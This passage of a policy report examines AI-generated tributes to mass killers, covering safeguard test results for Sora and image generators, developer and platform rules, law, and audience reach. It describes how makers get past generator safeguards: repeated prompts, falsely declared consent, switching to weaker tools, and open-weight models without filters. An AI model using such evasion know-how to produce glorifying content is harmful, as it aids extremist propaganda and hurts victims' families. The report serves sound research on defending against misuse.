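The two tests measured different things. OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts, ran them through a version of the model without the usual safeguards and graded the resulting videos. It then checked whether the safeguards caught the ones it had graded as unsafe. ADL started with prompts it considered hateful and counted refusals. If OpenAI's graders considered a video of a smiling killer acceptable, letting it through would not count as a failure in its test. The card combines extremism with hate and defines neither,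 so readers can't tell how OpenAI's graders would have treated such a video.

A persistent fan could still get past safeguards that fail only about 3% of the time. If someone tries ten different prompts, each with an independent 3.18% chance of producing an unsafe video that gets through, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9682¹⁰, or about 28%. The real figure could be lower, because Sora 2 also blocked prompts before generating anything, or higher, because makers copy methods that have already worked.

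The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports a lower failure rate on its extremism test than the previous version had, but OpenAI says none of the differences in unsafe images shown were statistically significant. The safeguards let no unsafe images reach the user, whereas 2.56% of the test prompts had produced one that did with the previous version. These percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, in which 2.56% would be one image. With no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 7%.

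Other developers publish even less on extremism in some of their cards. Heath found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a scenario for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Neither company defined the term. He found nothing similar in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are mainly language models, so even more thorough cards would contain little about depictions of killers dancing.

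Descriptions of safeguards are much easier to find than independent evidence of how well they work. In March 2026, OpenAI described Sora 2's safeguards for likeness, audio and harmful content, but included no outside data on their effectiveness, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

### Sora's closure

Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, which makers of tributes relied on. This created an unplanned test of what happens when such a tool is removed. OpenAI lists the product as unavailable as of 26 April 2026.

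Graphika expects the closure to reduce this kind of content only in the short term. Some users had already begun using Veo 3 and three Chinese tools, and Graphika thought it very likely (80 to 95% on its scale) that people making this content would use the same methods against other tools' safeguards.

This is good evidence that some makers could switch easily, but it doesn't show how many did. Graphika gives no figures for Sora or its replacements, and its research finished in April at the latest, when Sora had only just closed. Committed fans probably switched to other tools, while some casual users may have lost interest when the app disappeared.

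Closing Sora may also have pushed makers towards tools with weaker safeguards. In ADL's test, Veo 3 accepted twice as many prompts as Sora 2, but ADL didn't test the three Chinese tools, and Google may have improved Veo since. Still, the possibility suggests that removing one popular tool is a poor substitute for safeguards that several developers share.

### Tests for each kind of actor

The Christchurch Call report makes recommendations for developers, platforms, governments and the bodies that bring them together. It recommends that developers test their models against the language, symbols and habits of each kind of actor, and publish the results in system cards or transparency reports. VOX-Pol argues that a single category of "violent extremist content" hides the differences between these kinds of actor.

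The argument is convincing for tributes. A classifier might do well on Nazi symbols and still miss an Islamic State lion and a school shooter dressed as a cat, and one combined score would not show this. The tests would have to be much larger, though. If OpenAI divided 39 prompts among the report's four kinds of actor, each would get about ten. A model could pass all ten and still have a true failure rate of around 26%.

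Developers' tests would also need to cover people who don't fit these categories, such as the TCC fans of jihadists in ISD's study. A test of jihadist content based only on official Islamic State propaganda would miss them, so developers should probably test for types of tribute as well as types of actor. The tests also need matching harmless prompts, such as a documentary scene or a memorial to the victims, to check whether a safeguard distinguishes praise from reporting.

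ADL similarly recommends that companies test models on hateful stereotypes, employ specialists who follow extremist slang, and work with civil-society groups that can supply current terms. ADL has an interest in this advice, since it would be an obvious candidate for that work. But its 764 example supports the advice, because someone familiar with the network would have noticed the problem immediately.

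Several teams have already built tests of extremist misuse. Heath cites a 2024 West Point study that sent 2,250 requests to five platforms, and XGuard, a 2025 benchmark with 3,840 prompts. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both, but neither was a recurring test. Tech Against Terrorism plans further versions of its benchmark. Its first run graded nearly 2,500 text responses to requests for help with weapons, attack planning and similar tasks, and each conversation ended after one answer.

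Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark more relevant to tributes, which the Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing. It simulates long conversations, including some that glorify terrorist attacks, and a panel of researchers and practitioners checks whether the scenarios are realistic. The results, due later in 2026, should help show whether chatbots drift into admiring a killer over many messages, which ADL's single prompts could not measure. They won't help much with images or videos.

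Heath would go further and treat terrorism as a separate risk in the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use for their most capable models. He has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that works on red-teaming evaluations, so he knows the field, but his company could benefit from more testing. His proposal makes more sense for attack planning than for tributes, because those frameworks deal with catastrophic harms and a dancing video would never reach their thresholds. Fuller system cards and better product testing would be more useful for tributes.

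### Sharing signals

The Christchurch Call report also recommends regular channels for AI developers and social platforms to share information that helps detect misuse. A platform that found a new style of tribute could send examples to the developer, who could look for the prompts behind them. The developer could also warn platforms about a template or an attacker that had suddenly become popular. Sharing would help because each company sees only part of the evidence.

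The participants could build on existing groups. VOX-Pol points to the Signals Community of Practice, which GIFCT set up in early 2026, and to the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI developers share safety information, though the forum doesn't focus on extremism. VOX-Pol also wants outside researchers to contribute, since they often see material from niche sites that are unlikely to join a formal scheme. Heath proposes a similar pipeline inside GIFCT, in which specialists would check reports before distributing them.

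GIFCT's working group found that collaborative measures need money and sustained effort, raise legal and privacy concerns, and attract few small AI companies. GNET's report on a workshop adds declining trust between institutions and the public, disagreements over surveillance and civil rights, and fragmented governance. A signal from TikTok to OpenAI won't help if the person making the tributes has switched to a tool from a small company that belongs to no collaborative group.

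Privacy is a particular concern because many fans of killers are teenagers, and most aren't violent. If companies shared users' names, a 14-year-old who had made one tasteless video could end up on several watch lists. Sharing digital fingerprints, templates and descriptions of new trends would avoid much of this risk and still help with detection. Sharing names should require a much stronger reason, such as signs that someone is planning an attack.

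Common definitions would help too. Saltman and Gilmour recommend that companies develop a shared classification of how violent groups use AI, partly so that small developers can adopt it at less cost. Otherwise, one company may label content "glorification" while another labels the same content "dark humour", and a signal will mean different things to the sender and the recipient.

I expect signal-sharing to work best on tributes that are already popular. It could shorten the time a widely copied template stays in use and make the easiest methods stop working sooner. It would do much less about a video that a fan makes for ten friends in a closed chat, because the companies in the scheme might never see it.

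### What open-weight models leave out of reach

All of these remedies depend on a company still controlling the tool. The developer of an open-weight model publishes it as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt. The developer can't recall the file, update the copies people already have or see what they do with them. For this reason, *Guardrails Under Test* calls open release potentially irreversible.

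Its benchmark included two language models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Image and video generators are different systems, but many of their safeguards are separate programs that run on the company's servers. Someone who runs an open-weight generator at home can leave out the name filter, the upload check, the output classifier and the watermark. There is also no feed to moderate and no account for the developer to suspend.

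But the open model Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, was among the safest in the benchmark, as was Anthropic's Claude. *Guardrails Under Test* defends open release because it gives organisations privacy, lower costs and control over their own systems. It recommends testing models before release to see whether people can remove the safeguards, and extending obligations to companies that host open models for others. Those companies could run prompt filters and output classifiers even though the original developer no longer can.

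So far, the tributes that Graphika, Lucini and ISD describe come largely from consumer apps, which are easier to use than a model on a home computer. Better safeguards in those apps would affect much of the material monitors have found. If the apps became much stricter, the most determined makers could switch to open-weight models, and platforms would have to detect their videos without help from the tool that made them.

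## Where do the rules draw the line between depicting and glorifying an attacker?

Few of the rules that apply to tributes are about praising killers. AI developers mostly ban promoting or facilitating terrorism. Social platforms focus on terrorist groups, hatred and incitement, and British and EU law covers praise only when it encourages further attacks. A cheerful video of a school shooter may break none of these rules, but a rule broad enough to block it could also block a documentary about the shooting or a joke at the shooter's expense.

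### What AI developers ban

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November lists what customers may not do with the company's products, while its *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should respond. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* set equivalent rules for their users. The song generator Suno has community guidelines.

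| Company | Praise of attackers | Real people | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use for "terrorism or violence"; models must not praise "extremist agendas that promote violence" | No use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Models may discuss extremism critically or factually, as in news, history and education |
| Google | No content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism" | No undisclosed impersonation of anyone, "living or dead", in order to deceive | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit is much greater than the harm |
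| Anthropic | No promotion of terrorism or violent extremism; no glorifying of "graphic violence" | No impersonation that misleads people | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but only under the impersonation rule |
| Suno | No posts "promoting violence, terrorism, or hate", including "glorifying harm" | Songs that name well-known people may not generate | None in the rule itself |

Suno's wording is the broadest because it covers any song that glorifies harm, whether or not the killer was a terrorist. Its *Community Guidelines* (2026) allow Suno to remove songs and ban users, but a first offence may bring only a warning.

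Anthropic also prohibits trivialising graphic violence and celebrating people's suffering. A video of a killer dancing beside his death toll fits that description fairly well, though his fans could reply that it contains nothing graphic. OpenAI's rule for its models concerns agendas, so it would cover a poem that praises the Christchurch gunman's agenda by calling him a hero of his race, but not a love poem to a school shooter who had no agenda. For the love poem, a moderator would need to rely on the general ban on violence.

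OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) comes closer to addressing tributes by prohibiting "content glorifying terrorism or terrorist organizations", but even this wording leaves out killers who were not terrorists. The document survives in a copy outside OpenAI's website, and the company may have replaced it since.

Google's current ban on content that "facilitates" terrorism looks narrower than an earlier version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, which ruled out "promoting or generating" terrorist content. A flattering portrait of an attacker can promote terrorism without facilitating it in the ordinary sense of the word. However, Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* told users that the new text did not change enforcement, so the company may read "facilitates" more widely than they would. Google's *Policy guidelines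 for the Gemini app* add that the chatbot should avoid gratuitous violence and calls to attack people, but most tributes contain neither.

The Model Spec gives the clearest example of a line between depicting and glorifying. If a user asks for a piece of racist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful, the model should quote it, label it as propaganda and explain the harm. Quoting similar material without that context breaks the rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update to the Model Spec but list no change to this part.

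The method suits text because one answer can contain both the quotation and the criticism. An image generator usually returns only the picture, and the same picture of a gunman could be used in a lecture on propaganda or in a tribute to him.

### Whose consent?

Rules against impersonation work badly for tributes because nobody would think a video of a mass murderer dancing outside the mosque he attacked was real, and an imprisoned killer might gladly consent to being depicted.

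Consent checks also rely on users' honesty. Before OpenAI closed Sora, the company's *Creating with Sora safely* allowed users to animate photographs of friends and family if they declared that everyone shown had agreed. An attacker's fan could have passed that step by uploading a school photograph of the attacker and falsely declaring consent, although other checks might still have stopped the video.

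Complaint procedures have a similar weakness. Google lets people complain when someone uses their likeness in its image and video tools, but the person complaining must be an adult who appears in the content, so the parents of a murdered child could not complain on the child's behalf.

Some American states protect a person's likeness after death. In California, a public figure's heirs or estate control it for 70 years, according to Michigan Public (2025). It is doubtful that a school shooter counts as a public figure in this sense, but if he did, the right to object would belong to his family, not to the families of the people he killed.

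### What platforms ban

ISD compared the rules of ten platforms as of November 2025. It judged that X, Roblox and SoundCloud clearly prohibited promoting or inciting mass violence, while Instagram, TikTok and Tumblr did so only partially. It found no such rule on Reddit. Discord, Snapchat and Telegram did not mention mass violence, though Discord's broader rules probably covered it and Telegram's may have.

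Tumblr's result matters most for the TCC, because ISD considers Tumblr the community's main platform. The platform's rule applied when the violence targeted a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic minority, so it would not have covered posts glorifying a school shooter who fired at random.

Instagram's owner, Meta, takes a more promising approach. Its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals prohibits content that "glorifies, supports or represents" attacks, or attempted attacks, with multiple victims. The rule applies regardless of the attacker's motive, so it can cover a school shooter as easily as a jihadist. ISD still rated the policy's coverage as partial.

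TikTok's rules probably stayed as ISD found them for at least a few months. In a report to California's attorney general covering late 2025, TikTok said it had not updated its community guidelines since its previous report.

Platforms also allow legitimate uses. YouTube has long exempted educational, documentary, scientific and artistic videos from its ban on violent extremist content if they give enough context. X's rule on violent speech, as introduced in 2023, prohibited glorifying violence but allowed satire and art that expressed a viewpoint without instigating harm. Meta lets users report on, discuss or condemn attackers.

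In January 2024, YouTube added a rule aimed at AI and began removing realistic simulations of dead children, or of victims of major violent events, describing their own deaths. The rule would cover some of the Edgesphere videos in which murder victims speak, but not a video that shows only the killer.

### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the UK Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person is likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends to encourage terrorism or is reckless about doing so. Glorifying terrorist acts counts as indirect encouragement if the public could reasonably infer that the acts are "conduct that should be emulated by them in existing circumstances". The Act defines glorification as any form of praise or celebration. A statement may consist of images or sounds without words,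 so an AI-made video or song can qualify.

Many tributes would still pass this test because the law is about glorifying terrorist acts, and fans often admire the man instead. ISD notes that TCC members discuss the haircut of a white supremacist who murdered nine people at a Black church more than they defend his views. The Indonesian edit captioned with advice to copy a Bali bomber's hair but not his actions would be very hard to prosecute.

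British courts have dealt with more explicit videos. In January 2023, a judge in Manchester jailed a 19-year-old for eleven and a half years for encouraging terrorism with home-made far-right videos and trying to make a gun with a 3D printer. His videos openly called for racist killing, so a jury did not have to infer their message.

EU Regulation 2021/784 lets national authorities order platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour. Its definition of terrorist content includes material that advocates terrorist offences, "such as by the glorification of terrorist acts", if this creates a danger that someone will commit such an offence. The definition excludes material published for education, journalism, art, research or the prevention of terrorism. Authorities must assess the true purpose, so labelling a video "for educational purposes" isn't enough to exempt it.

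New Zealand's Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993 treats a publication as objectionable if it deals with matters such as crime, cruelty or violence in a way that makes its availability "likely to be injurious to the public good". Censors must give particular weight to whether it promotes criminal acts or terrorism, and must also consider its overall effect, artistic or educational merit, intended purpose and likely audience. Distributing or possessing a publication they class as objectionable is a crime.

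None of these laws depends on how someone made an image, so rulings on hand-made tributes are a reasonable guide to AI ones. Two New Zealand rulings involved similar material. In October 2019, the Chief Censor banned a video game that glorified the Christchurch attack, although it showed an invented scene and no real killing. Earlier that year, a court jailed a Christchurch businessman for 21 months for distributing the gunman's video. He had also sent a copy to someone who was to add crosshairs and a count of the dead. Dancing-killer videos include the same kind of count, but not the murders that made the gunman's video so clearly objectionable.

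American law is far more permissive. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the government can punish people for advocating violence only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Praise for a past attack rarely meets either condition, but prosecutors can use it as evidence of another crime. When they charged two leaders of the Terrorgram Collective with soliciting murder and hate crimes, among other offences, they cited the network's practice of calling killers saints to explain how it encouraged attacks.

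The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so OpenAI or TikTok can ban a tribute that Congress could not. Company rules are therefore the only limit on most tributes made and posted in the United States.

### Killers without an ideology

Under British law, an attack is terrorism only if its purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Prosecutors found no such cause behind the Southport murders of July 2024. ISD describes the attacker as obsessed with violence and fascinated by genocide, neither of which is a cause in this sense. Section 1 might therefore not cover a video that urges viewers to copy him, even though it could cover a nearly identical video about the Christchurch gunman.

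After the Southport attack, Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, considered whether the definition of terrorism should change. In March 2025 he advised against widening it and proposed a new offence of preparing a mass killing. That would help police to intervene before an attack, but it would not cover people who celebrate one afterwards. Britain has offences that don't require an ideological motive, such as encouraging murder or sending a grossly offensive message, but neither is designed to deal with admiring portraits of attackers.

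EU law is slightly wider because its terrorist aims include seriously intimidating a population, which an attacker can want without a political motive. But the attack must also be capable of seriously damaging a country or an international organisation, so many school shootings probably would not qualify. New Zealand avoids this problem because its censors can act on the promotion of any crime.

Company rules often have the same gap as British law. ISD found that platforms' extremism policies usually cover terrorist groups or hatred of a protected group, and the TCC, which has no hierarchy or common message, fits neither. ISD therefore recommends that platforms judge behaviour, such as encouraging violence, without first asking which movement a user belongs to. It also warns against treating 764 and the TCC as new organisations to add to a list, because members regroup under other names.

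ISD wants a separate approach, but it argues that new policies are "not necessarily required", since rules on child safety, cybercrime, incitement and sexual abuse already cover most of the harm these networks do. It mainly wants the teams responsible for those rules to work together.

That is persuasive for 764, whose members break several rules at once, but much less so for tributes. ISD's comparison lists 17 harms, from sextortion to arson, and venerating killers is not among them, so its conclusion that platform rules are "relatively comprehensive" can't be applied to tributes. ISD also observes that TCC members rarely, if ever, encourage violence directly. If so, better enforcement of existing rules would leave many tributes online. Platforms with no equivalent of Meta's wording on multiple-victim violence probably do need a new rule.

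### An inaccurate "documentary"

In 2009 a gunman killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. CBS News' *AI-generated videos of deadly Fort Hood shooting are spreading online* examines a two-part AI re-creation of the attack, posted by a Facebook page. One caption describes it as "intended solely for education, documentary and historical analysis purposes".

The videos re-enact the shooting carelessly, which is probably upsetting for survivors, but they do not praise the gunman. A moderator who saw only the videos would notice a misspelled base name and gibberish on signs. Someone who knew the case would also notice that the soldiers wear the wrong uniforms, that firefighters enter the building during the gunfire although the first responders were police officers, and that the officer who ended the attack is missing. CBS News criticises the videos for inaccuracy and does not describe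 them as admiring the gunman.

The account is better evidence of purpose than the caption. Its listed address belongs to a tattoo shop and its phone number to a home-remodelling company, and the reporters could not identify its owner. A serious educator would be unlikely to hide this way. But a fake address does not show that the owner likes the killer, and wanting views is a simpler explanation. Comments could show whether fans had adopted the videos, but not what the maker intended.

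On this evidence, the videos are bad history rather than tributes to attackers. A prominent AI label and a correction would address the main problem, and removing the videos for glorification would define the word too broadly.

### A parody of killer fandom

An account that mocks killers' fans has to imitate them. It may post the same romantic edits with slightly sillier captions, and a single post can look exactly like a sincere one.

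A disclaimer doesn't settle whether an account glorifies attackers. According to ISD, a significant number of TCC members state on their profiles that they do not condone violence. ISD acknowledges that these users say they don't glorify killers, but argues that their research and fan content keep the community going. A parody account could use the same disclaimer just as sincerely and have the same effect.

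The account's history is more revealing. A satirist would probably mock the fans' excuses or draw attention to the people those fans ignore. Someone who takes requests for particular killers, or whose jokes all rely on an attacker having killed few people, is taking part in the fandom, whatever the profile claims. Viewers may miss the joke in either case. Graphika found admiring comments under videos that ridiculed attackers.

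The rules give satire only limited protection. Anthropic's exemption for satire applies to impersonation, so it would not excuse a parody that promoted violence. British law offers a defence to publishers who did not intend to encourage terrorism, if it was clear that the statement neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement. Much of this humour depends on leaving the publisher's views unclear, so the publisher could lose the defence.

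### An attacker in a harmless scene

Suppose someone posts an AI-generated picture of a school shooter stroking a cat. Even a moderator who recognises him can't tell from the picture alone whether it is a tribute. It might come from a drama about his childhood, or from an article about how fans make killers look lovable.

A picture that includes a halo or a death toll is much more likely to express admiration. Without such a sign, a moderator has to rely on the caption, which can also be ambiguous. ISD describes a debate among Columbine fans over whether the attack had 13 victims or 15, counting the two attackers. Someone who mourns all 15 in a caption may be expressing pity for two suicidal teenagers, or may be equating the murderers with the people they murdered. A moderator would need to look at the rest of the account to tell which.

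A British prosecutor would struggle to build a case over the cat picture, even if the caption were adoring, because it praises a person and shows no act for anyone to copy. American law would almost certainly protect it. A platform that bans glorifying individual attackers could remove it, but only after someone had identified the attacker and understood what the post meant.

### What broad and narrow rules cost

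Meta used to treat the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", as praise, and removed posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. In March 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, reported that the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on the company's platforms. But *shaheed* has several meanings, and people use it in news reports, academic discussion and mourning. The board found that the ban had suppressed a great deal of legitimate speech, mostly by Muslims and Arabic speakers, and Meta later narrowed it.

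Automated removal can also destroy evidence. In 2017, YouTube introduced software to find extremist videos faster, and it took down footage that Syrian groups had collected to document war crimes. YouTube restored some of it after the groups complained. Researchers who study tributes face a similar risk, because a report on saint cards has to describe them and often shows them. The risk is greater in New Zealand, where possessing objectionable material is a crime, though censors can grant exemptions to researchers and journalists.

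Narrow rules also cause harm, mostly to victims' families. A ban limited to explicit calls for violence would leave up most of the dancing, romantic and comic videos that Lucini and Graphika describe. VOX-Pol sees the same weakness in the thresholds that regulators use.

The Oversight Board's solution for *shaheed* suggests a middle course. It recommended removing such posts when they broke another rule or contained other signals of violence, such as a weapon or a reference to a particular attack. A similar rule could remove tributes that feature a recognisable perpetrator of an attack on multiple victims, whatever his motive, together with a sign of approval such as a halo, a death toll presented as a score, or an invitation to copy him. This would cover most of the dancing videos with death tolls. It would miss the man with the cat, but that seems acceptable because the rule would also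 leave biographies and news reports alone. Moderators would still need to check the context, since a researcher might post the same video to criticise it.

AI developers can be stricter than platforms because refusing to generate an image usually restricts expression less than removing a post. A platform that removes a post suppresses something a person has already published, and may penalise the account. A journalist who can't generate an image of a mass murderer can use a photograph, and a cartoonist can draw one by hand. A refusal does more harm to a film-maker who depends on AI to re-create an event that no camera recorded. Google's policy allows for an exception in such a case. OpenAI offers exceptions to approved partners, which is unlikely to help a student making a first documentary.

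## Does AI give tributes a wider reach than hand-made ones had?

AI has probably increased the number of people who see tributes to attackers, but monitors have not measured by how much. To do so, they would have to estimate how many people would have seen tributes without AI tools. Some fans who now animate a killer's photograph would have edited a video by hand instead, and some of the animation's viewers would have watched that video. Those viewers should not be counted as part of the increase, so the increase is usually smaller than the total audience for AI tributes.

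Comparing tributes from before and after 2024 doesn't show whether AI widened their reach, because other things changed too. *TikTok Serving as a Refuge for a Fandom Encouraging the Next* (2026), by the non-profit Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), describes the TCC's move to TikTok from platforms such as Tumblr. Memes, edits and AI videos of killers now circulate together on TikTok. The platform often shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, so hand-made edits probably gained viewers from the move too.

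### Four ways to gain viewers

AI could let more people make tributes, or let each maker produce more of them. It could also help each tribute stay online longer before a platform removes it, or make it more popular while it is there. As a rough approximation, these effects multiply:

total views = makers × items per maker × days online × views per item per day

Twice as many makers would therefore add nothing if each item drew half as many views per day.

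The most plausible effects of AI are that more people make tributes and that more tributes are made. The templates and reusable clips that Lucini found in Viggle take little skill to use, and makers who take requests have a reason to keep producing. But there were prolific makers before these tools existed. In July 2022, GNET described TikTok accounts devoted to memes and edits of terrorists and mass shooters. If AI mainly helps people like these work faster, many of the new tributes will reach people who already follow them.

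The number of tributes can grow much faster than their total views, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose fans post 100 hand-made tributes in a month, and each gets 2,000 views. The next month they post another 100, plus 300 AI tributes that get 500 views each. If 40% of the AI views, or 60,000, replace views that hand-made tributes would have had, the number of tributes quadruples but total views rise by only 45%, from 200,000 to 290,000.

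| | Items | Views per item | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: hand-made | 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| With AI: hand-made | 100 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| With AI: AI tributes | 300 | 500 | 150,000 |
| With AI: all tributes | 400 | 725 | 290,000 |

The number of items rises by 300%, but views rise by only 45%. A monitor could also truthfully report that AI tributes make up 75% of the items and 52% of the views. Only the 45% figure shows how much AI increased total views.

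That result depends heavily on how many AI views replace views of hand-made tributes. The total would rise by 75% if none did and would not rise if all did. AI tributes could also enlarge the audience for hand-made ones, if people who see one of a killer dancing look for more. Neither Lucini nor Graphika estimates this effect, and it can't be measured from view counts alone.

Even a real rise in views might not mean a wider reach, because one fan can watch the same video many times. Some views may not come from people. After the Southport murders, according to CREST, a new TikTok account posted AI-generated protest posters that quickly drew 57,000 views. Tech Against Terrorism linked the posters' spread to coordinated networks of bots.

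### What monitors know about views

Published figures on the reach of AI tributes are vague. VOX-Pol reports that some of the extreme-right images and videos in the Christchurch Call research received "many thousands of engagements" on platforms like TikTok. Graphika found that videos pairing killers romantically "regularly gained thousands of views and likes". These figures show that some AI tributes attract viewers, but they don't include a total or show how the least popular ones did.

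The jihadist AI clips in ISD's collection averaged about 36,000 views each, compared with 1,281 for the Christchurch videos without AI that the Counter Extremism Project found on X. This 28-fold difference doesn't show that AI gives tributes a wider reach, because the two collections come from different platforms and years and contain tributes to different attackers. Some of the videos on X had also been online for only a few days, and a few very popular clips could have raised ISD's average.

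An AI video could attract more viewers than an ordinary edit. Makers can put a killer into whatever dance or joke is popular that week, and people who like the trend may watch without knowing who he is. Graphika saw AI videos in which popular streamers appeared to endorse groups such as 764, and thought the makers were very likely using famous faces to draw in audiences and recruits. Those videos promote groups, but a tribute could use a celebrity's face in the same way.

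Research on the reach of other AI content is mixed. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) examines 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk. Their more than 43,000 posts, most of them made with AI, had 4.5 billion views, an average of over 100,000 each. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* concludes from engagement figures that covert influence operations using AI still have a limited ability to reach real audiences. Their output often has poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and websites built from templates.

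Neither finding applies easily to tributes. AI Forensics looked for accounts that try to game TikTok's recommendations by posting in volume, so the average is weak evidence about a fan with a few hundred followers. The operations in *Cheap Tricks* try to persuade strangers who have no reason to care, whereas makers of tributes usually know their audience's jokes and favourite killers because they belong to it. The two studies do suggest that ease of production alone doesn't guarantee viewers.

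### CyberWell's 307 posts

The most detailed figures concern AI-generated antisemitism. *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors hatred of Jews on social media, analyses 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026. The posts appeared on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had 30,345,631 views in total, or about 99,000 each. Both figures are slightly too low because they leave out views of still images on Facebook and Instagram.

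Posts that called for, glorified or justified violence against Jews made up 33.22% of the collection and received 33.66% of the views, so their audience per post was not noticeably larger than that of the other posts. However, they received 41.41% of the likes, comments and shares, or about 40% more per post than the others.

The whole collection had about one like, comment or share for every eleven views. If the videos VOX-Pol describes had the same ratio, their "many thousands of engagements" would mean tens of thousands of views. That is only a guess, because VOX-Pol doesn't define an engagement and fans of killers may react more often than other viewers.

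Most of the posts CyberWell collected are not tributes to attackers. The most common theme, found in a third of them, is the claim that Jews are greedy. The violent posts often don't honour an attacker either. A significant share of the collection uses one AI-generated song, which celebrates deaths in Israel during its war with Iran in June 2025. One video shows a fictional gunman killing a Jewish family. An image made after the Bondi Beach attack falsely suggests that a survivor faked his injuries, but it doesn't praise the attackers.

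Some posts come closer to being tributes. CyberWell says several praise people who attacked Jews, and describes an Arabic-language video on X that echoes the manifesto of the man who carried out the 2025 shooting at the Capital Jewish Museum in Washington. The video presents violence against Jews as an ethical response to Israel's actions. But CyberWell does not count tributes separately, so we can't tell how many of the 30 million views they received.

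The figures also depend on which posts the analysts found. They used keyword searches, detection software and manual review, which are more likely to turn up a post that thousands of people have shared than one that nobody noticed. Suppose there are 1,000 posts, of which ten have a million views each and the other 990 have 100 each. The true average is about 10,000 views. An analyst who finds all ten popular posts and 90 of the others will calculate an average of about 100,000, ten times too high.

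The same analyst would still find 99% of all the views, so selecting visible posts distorts an average much more than a total. CyberWell's figure of 30 million is therefore useful as a minimum for views of antisemitic AI posts, but its average of 99,000 per post is a poor guide to how many views an ordinary user's post would get.

CyberWell reported that nearly 60,000 TikTok videos used an AI-generated audio clip that blames Israel for the 9/11 attacks, and that the first 50 videos had over 50 million views between them. Those 50 were clearly not typical, because if the rest had been equally popular, the clip would have had about 60 billion views, or more than seven for every person on Earth.

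Popularity also depended on who was posting. One Instagram account, which specialised in fake news broadcasts, supplied 5.54% of the posts and 18.59% of the views. By my calculation, that is 17 posts averaging roughly 330,000 views each, compared with 85,000 for posts from other accounts. An established following or a talent for jokes could explain the difference, and either would also help someone posting hand-made videos.

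Journalists have good reasons to highlight widely seen posts, but the view counts of those posts would be a misleading guide to how many people see the rest. TBIJ, for example, found anti-migrant AI videos on TikTok and highlighted the most popular one, which had nearly 4 million views.

### Do AI tributes stay online longer?

If harmless-looking tributes are harder for platforms to detect, as Lucini and VOX-Pol think, they may also stay online longer. Researchers at Neu-Ulm University of Applied Sciences in Germany make a similar argument about Agartha, the mythical underground kingdom that appears in some of Graphika's videos. They analysed a network of more than 43,000 TikTok videos about it. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Hollow‑Earth Myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok*, they think platforms usually remove overt propaganda before it reaches a mass audience. Far-right users therefore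 often use AI to disguise racial ideology as fantasy or science fiction.

If this is right, AI could increase the audience for tributes even if the number of tributes stayed the same. A video that stays online for a month has thirty times as long to be seen as one that stays up for a day. The gain in views would probably be much smaller than thirtyfold, because many videos get most of their views soon after posting.

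CyberWell's removal figures offer a partial check on whether AI posts are more likely to stay online. Excluding X, platforms removed about 67% of its AI posts and 66% of the antisemitic posts in its 2025 annual report, by my calculation from the removal rates CyberWell gives for X. With X included, the figures are 63.5% and 52.53%. That gap is wider mainly because X, which removes little, supplied 37% of the posts in the annual report and only 8.1% of the AI posts.

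On the other four platforms, there was hardly any difference. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because explicit violence was more than twice as common among the AI posts, and platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that contained it but only about half of the remaining AI posts. If the two collections had contained equal amounts of violence, the AI posts might have survived more often than the others. CyberWell found that the AI posts still online mostly relied on coded language, humour or stereotypes, which fits the argument that mild-looking content is harder to catch.

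These percentages also don't show how long each post stayed online. CyberWell infers from the high view counts that platforms often removed violent posts late, but a viral video can collect hundreds of thousands of views in a day. CyberWell reports posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube as a trusted partner, so its own reports may have led to some of the removals. Tributes that no monitor finds could stay online much longer.

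People could also disguise tributes without AI. At least one of the TikTok videos that researchers found on the fourth anniversary of the Christchurch attack showed the shooting itself, heavily obscured, according to Spectrum News NY1's *Report charges TikTok failing to moderate extremist content* (2023). More recently, Tell MAMA, a British organisation that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, traced a version of the Christchurch footage that looks like a popular video game. It seems to have come from a TikTok account in Brazil that turns real killings into animation. A British neo-Nazi account shared it on X in 2025 and again in 2026, in posts that encouraged attacks on mosques.

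TikTok removed the Christchurch animation, but animations of other killings in the same style were still available when Tell MAMA wrote about them. Tell MAMA does not say whether the maker used AI. The footage would count as AI content if it was made with an animation filter, but as hand-made if someone rebuilt the scene in a game. Either method might have disguised the footage equally well, so even if such videos stayed online longer, AI would not necessarily be the reason.

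### The audience hand-made tributes already had

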